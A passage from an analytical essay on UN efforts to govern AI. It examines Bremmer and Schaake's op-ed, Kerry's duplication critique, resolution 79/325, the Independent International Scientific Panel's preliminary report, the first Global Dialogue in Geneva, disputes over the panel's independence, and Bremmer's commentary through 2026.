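Alexander's evidence of authoritarian influence is weaker. She named the United States, Europe, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Japan as the objectors, and said the AI proposals were part of their reason. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), from the organisation that runs Germany's internet domain, also lists Russia and the G77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. So Russia rejected a text that, by her account, should have suited it. Her worry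 could still be justified, because a government can reject one draft and hope to control the institutions that follow.

The op-ed answers the part of her objection about power, but not the complaints about procedure. A UN that aims to align governments without compelling them is not taking over AI policy, and the Compact gave neither new body any authority over states or companies. Artigas had made the same point on Bremmer's panel, saying the group did not think the UN was the right place to regulate AI globally.

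It also does not cover authoritarian influence. Bremmer had partly addressed this on stage, saying that Americans, Russians, Chinese and Europeans in the group had agreed on basic principles with little trouble. But he also said that countries agree on human rights "even if they don't implement them", so easy agreement on principles offers little reassurance. Political pressure could do the most damage in the scientific panel. Global Partners Digital warned that the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure to drop or soften findings for geopolitical reasons, and wanted the AI panel to record disagreements openly. Bremmer and Schaake held up the IPCC as a model without mentioning this problem.

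### The charge of duplication

Three weeks before the final report's release, Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, reviewed a leaked draft in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024). He did not oppose a UN role in itself, and he praised the draft's plans to give poorer countries access to AI, but he objected to most of the rest. He wrote that the interim report had promised an approach that built on existing networks, whereas the draft put a UN "superstructure" on top of them.

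His main argument was that other groups were already doing the work. The G7 had written a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and 53 countries had endorsed it. The OECD tracked national policies and AI incidents, several governments had set up safety institutes, and an expert panel appointed by Britain had published a first scientific report on advanced AI. He argued that small groups of like-minded countries could move faster than 193 governments with very different interests, and that if one forum stalled, others could carry on. He complained that the draft never specified which tasks concerning AI's risks nobody was performing. He accepted that AI needed global cooperation but denied that this meant it needed global governance.

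Kerry also criticized the count of 118 excluded countries. He wrote that it overlooked the African Union's participation in G7 summits and the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which every UN member state had helped to adopt. Six weeks later, Bremmer and Schaake made the stronger claim that 118 countries were party to "no AI governance framework at all". That claim is wrong as worded, and their description of the Advisory Body's work as the "first genuinely global effort to govern AI" is also hard to reconcile with the UNESCO recommendation.

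Bremmer and Schaake's answer to Kerry is that existing efforts were fragmented and that most left out the global South. The point about the global South has some force even after Kerry's corrections, because attending a G7 summit as a guest is not the same as having a vote. The main disagreement is over fragmentation, which they saw as a weakness and Kerry saw as a strength. They gave no reason to think that a UN dialogue would make conflicting rules compatible when the OECD had not.

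The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) partly matched what Kerry wanted. States agreed that the panel would draw on existing national and international work and that UN efforts would "complement" those elsewhere. They committed much less to capacity-building, which Kerry thought should be the UN's main job and which most excited Bremmer. In the draft of 26 June, the Secretary-General was still to establish a fund. Under the adopted text, he would only suggest ways to raise voluntary money.

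### Whether AI's politics are positive-sum

In the op-ed, Bremmer seemed to reverse a position he had taken 14 months earlier. *The AI power paradox*, which he wrote with Suleyman, warned that AI threatened the primacy of states and that Washington and Beijing treated leadership in it as zero-sum. The op-ed, which he wrote with Schaake, said that AI "should not pose an existential threat to incumbent governments and companies", provided that people shared it safely and it complied with international law.

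In a version that the *Philippine Star* printed in November, Bremmer applied the claim more narrowly, to "the widespread availability of AI", which suggests a way to reconcile the two. Widening access to AI is different from racing to build the most powerful systems. If a health ministry in Zambia obtains a model that helps nurses diagnose malaria, neither Google nor the American government loses anything, and Google may gain a customer. Bremmer had made this point on stage, describing wider access as "creating market opportunities". But only one country can lead the race, and his aside about arms control shows that he regarded the race as a separate problem.

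This distinction removes most of the conflict over the word "zero-sum", but it works less well for the essay's claim about states. Bremmer and Suleyman had listed the cheap spread of powerful models among the dangers. On their account, wide availability is harmless only if somebody can keep it safe, and neither the Advisory Body nor the Compact gave anyone the means to do that. Guterres had told Bremmer in September that the concentration of AI in a few private companies was "a threat to our institutions".

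When Bremmer suggested on the panel that wider use of AI simply added to what everybody had, Alondra Nelson, another member of the Advisory Body, offered what she called a "slight push back". She said people in poorer countries did not want to miss out, but were also concerned about the mining of minerals for AI, its effects on the climate and the labour used to prepare its training data. Bremmer conceded that making AI tools would add to some of the problems they were meant to solve.

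Between April and September, states weakened the fund more than any other proposal, though it should have been among the easiest to accept if everybody gains from wider access. They weakened it because some countries have to pay first, even when all stand to benefit.

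## The UN panel and dialogue in practice, and Bremmer's comments in 2025 and 2026

In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details to later talks, which took 11 months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).

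No country asked for a vote, though the United States could easily have done so. That same morning it demanded one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It forced a vote on AI six months later, when the Assembly was appointing the panel's members.

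### What states kept and what they cut

States kept the outline of the Advisory Body's 2024 design but made it smaller. The right-hand column below is based on the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Feature | Advisory Body's design, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50, in a personal capacity | 40, in a personal capacity |
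| Term | Three to five years at first | Three years |
| Regular output | Annual report and quarterly digests | Annual report |
| Output between reports | Special reports on new risks | Thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Governments inform each other voluntarily | No mention |
| Staff | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Existing staff from across the UN |

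States also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. Neither can therefore address AI in armed conflict, which was a leading worry in the Advisory Body's survey, or the arms control agreements that Bremmer thought the United States and China would need.

The Global Dialogue may not last long. The resolution calls it annual but schedules only two sessions, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and leaves the future of both the Dialogue and the panel to a review of the Global Digital Compact. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028. He writes that states could use it to start work on a legal agreement or to close both bodies down.

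The panel's staffing differed from what states had intended. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In its *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that governments were unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and for control of AI policy, and states wanted them to handle logistics without advising the panel on substance. The states therefore asked for support from across the UN system.

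The United Nations says its digital technology office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat with help from other agencies. Gill was previously the Advisory Body's secretary. This arrangement is close to what the Advisory Body recommended, a small central office supporting both the panel and the dialogue, although governments had declined to ask for one.

### The American vote against the panel

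More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, and Guterres proposed 40 of them. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Desmarais also quotes her in *UN creates first global AI safety panel* as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

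Neither the panel nor the dialogue can dictate anything, and Washington had let the resolution that created them pass. The objection makes more sense as a warning about what the UN might attempt next, which Fiona Alexander had feared in 2024. Despite the objection, two Americans sit on the panel, the most the resolution allows from any one country.

Russia, China and European states voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue".

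### The preliminary report

In March 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The panel released its first report on 1 July, which Ressa said the members had written in about a month and a half. The United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

This was faster than sceptics had expected. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, had argued that international bodies working by consensus could not keep up with AI. The panel showed that it could write quickly, but, as the paper also argued, the UN still cannot make anyone act on what it writes.

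The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives figures for how concentrated AI is. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries shared 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91 per cent of the models.

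The last figure fits Bremmer's idea of a technopolar order, but it does not show whether a government could overrule the companies. The US government did so in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

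The panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. These figures end in May 2026, which Ressa said already felt "like a while ago" when she presented them.

The evidence on jobs is thinner. One study found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies could differ in ways other than the country.

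The panel also repeated without qualification the UN trade and development agency's figure of 118 countries outside major discussions of AI governance. Cameron Kerry had disputed that figure in 2024.

The UN Scientific Panel's most awkward finding may be that government experts mostly see the safety tests that developers choose to share, so assurance that a system is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel depends on the same goodwill, because it can only review existing research and lacks the access to laboratories that Suleyman had wanted.

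The panel warned about concentrated power but also wanted AI to spread to poorer countries, and suggested that the global fund Guterres had proposed "may help". McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that these aims conflict. A country can build its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If large technology companies supply the fund, they may gain more dependent customers. This complicates Bremmer and Schaake's claim that sharing AI is positive-sum, because a country can gain from access to AI and still lose control over how it works.

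### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The Advisory Body had dropped the 2023 essay's idea that the scientific body should assess policy options, and the General Assembly went further by requiring the panel's annual report to be "non-prescriptive".

According to the UN transcript of the launch, an Al Jazeera correspondent asked the co-chairs why they had not called for an international organisation to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that if the panel recommended policies, "our work would become very politicized". He said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as had happened to some extent when governments argued over the IPCC's summaries.

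An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent its early years describing climate change and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that scientists could still campaign as individuals, as he and Ressa do, and that the UN had given the political task to the Global Dialogue. Ressa agreed that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

The Geneva meeting had no power to prescribe policy either. Under the resolution, the Global Dialogue exists to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Bengio's argument for separating science from policy is reasonable, but the separation works only if somebody makes the policy.

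The separation was incomplete. Besides speaking favorably of the global fund, the panel judged some policies more promising than others. Ressa told reporters that the panel's "strongest directional claim", which most readers would call a recommendation, was that governments should regulate the systems that manipulate people instead of policing individual pieces of content.

### The first Global Dialogue

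The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN member states took part. The Advisory Body meant the dialogue to close the representation gap, and it succeeded in that narrow sense.

During the preparations, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments saw capacity-building as the main purpose, while most other groups put safety first. A body that must serve both purposes will find it difficult to concentrate on the emergencies that had worried Bremmer and Suleyman.

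The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The delegation was modest for a country with three-quarters of the leading computing power, but the United States did not boycott the dialogue. Guterres called for a global system of governance. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the resolution excludes military AI.

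In 2024, Kerry had attacked the UN's plans as duplication. The account he wrote with Tanner and colleagues includes the views of experts who met later in July under a rule of anonymity. Some saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The group doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

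One participant raised a recent security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. The Advisory Body's plan was for governments to discuss this kind of incident. The next session of the Global Dialogue is in May 2027, ten months after the breach, and its listed topics do not include incidents.

Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers were gathering their own partners. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth, at a summit on supply chains for chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Experts at the July meeting thought the Chinese organisation was mostly for show, and several asked what the American initiative had to offer, but both now compete with the UN.

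### The dispute over independence

The panel advises every government, so it is useful only if governments believe it. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. States had readily agreed during the negotiations that the panel should be independent of such firms, but the resolution doesn't limit the number of members from industry. It only bars more than two members from sharing an employer or a nationality.

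Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but the panel works by broad agreement, so a few firm objections can lead to softer wording. Ressa called the report the "floor of our concern" because contested findings had needed the most negotiation. Nothing suggests that the four members weakened anything in the report, which is often critical of AI companies.

Tucker and colleagues published their criticism on 8 July. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body with Bremmer. The critics noted that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) without giving amounts or conditions. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the panel had not published what they disclosed. The critics said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted public declarations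 and a standing committee that could make members withdraw from a subject.

They also complained that the panel had played down disagreements it was supposed to document, and that it relied heavily on evidence from developers while warning against letting developers assess themselves. Ressa's description of the drafting supports the first complaint. Global Partners Digital had asked in 2024 for a panel that recorded disagreements openly, but the preliminary report mostly does not record them.

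Their doubts about government interference are easier to answer. They wrote that it was unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line. According to the report's preface, the panel has full discretion over the report's content, and the United Nations says the panel's findings need no UN approval. The panel is therefore freer from government interference than the IPCC, but it is behind on conflicts of interest because the IPCC has a committee to review what its scientists disclose.

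The argument resumed on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper *Byline Times* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology it assesses. His headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. The resolution requires people to declare conflicts but does not bar those who have them, so this acknowledgement does not amount to a breach. It strengthens the case for the committee that Tucker and colleagues had proposed, because declaring a conflict gives no protection unless someone acts on the declaration.

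### Bremmer's comments

Bremmer supported a UN role soon after the resolution. At an AI summit in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, he warned that whoever won the AI race would largely determine "what society looks like", and added, "That's kind of why you need the UN". GZERO Media (2025) recorded the discussion for Global Stage, a series it produces in partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft has a large interest in AI rules, although there is no evidence that the company influences what Bremmer says.

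In February 2026, the month of the General Assembly's vote, Bremmer told a Global Stage interviewer at the Munich Security Conference that there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. GZERO Media added in its summary that the two countries had no governance framework or coordination. It also generously described technology companies, one of which sponsors the series, as "stepping in to promote the rule of law".

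A lack of trust does not by itself rule out the arrangement between Washington and Beijing that Bremmer had proposed in 2023, since rivals inspect each other's weapons because they do not trust each other. But the two governments would first have to agree to inspections, and Bremmer saw no sign of such an agreement.

On 21 July, two weeks after the Geneva meeting, Bremmer (2026) argued for global oversight in *Why AI needs a global referee*. He said it "can't just be the tech companies" or the US government that oversees AI. Start-ups in many places already used Chinese models because they were cheap and increasingly competitive, so American rules alone would not work. He compared AI with nuclear weapons and financial crises, and wanted governments to monitor it, warn each other of threats and prevent harmful uses. The UN bodies can help with monitoring and warnings, but preventing harmful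 uses would need something closer to the Geotechnology Stability Board he had proposed earlier.

Bremmer was blunter by the end of August, when he discussed why AI had become so politically charged in America and why "almost nobody is actually governing it" in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (Bremmer, 2026). In mid-September, he argued in *The AI risks being ignored* (Bremmer, 2026) that the dangers in the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. Two days later, *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (Bremmer, 2026) examined a wave of predictions of doom.

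He then took part in a Global Stage panel during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. According to GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026), the panel's theme was that the greatest risks may come from people's choices rather than the technology. Bremmer had ranked the dangers the same way in 2023.

Guterres returned to Bremmer's programme that week. Two years earlier, they had agreed that AI was above all an opportunity. In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), Guterres called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity and warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would end in catastrophe. The next day, Bremmer (2026) said in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* that the two countries appeared to be heading towards confrontation instead of cooperation.

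On 15 November, Bremmer interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, for GZERO Media's *The high stakes of the global AI race* (2026), about the contest with China and the difficulty democracies have in controlling AI. On 30 November, Bremmer (2026) argued in *How AI is changing what it means to be human* that AI was advancing faster than society could adapt, whereas the 2023 essay had focused mainly on governments' inability to keep up.

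In these comments, Bremmer clearly made a case for the UN only in Abu Dhabi. GZERO Media's summaries of his other comments do not mention the UN Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, even in July, when both were in the news. The summaries are a few sentences long, and Bremmer may have said more about the two bodies on air. But the summaries give far more prominence to the race between the United States and China than to the institutions he helped design.

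### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN's existing process is slower and less ambitious. After the New York session in May 2027, governments are to hold consultations on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. That review may not begin until October 2027 and could run well into 2028. To meet Guterres's deadline, governments would have to start a separate negotiation almost at once. He will not lead it, because his term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026.
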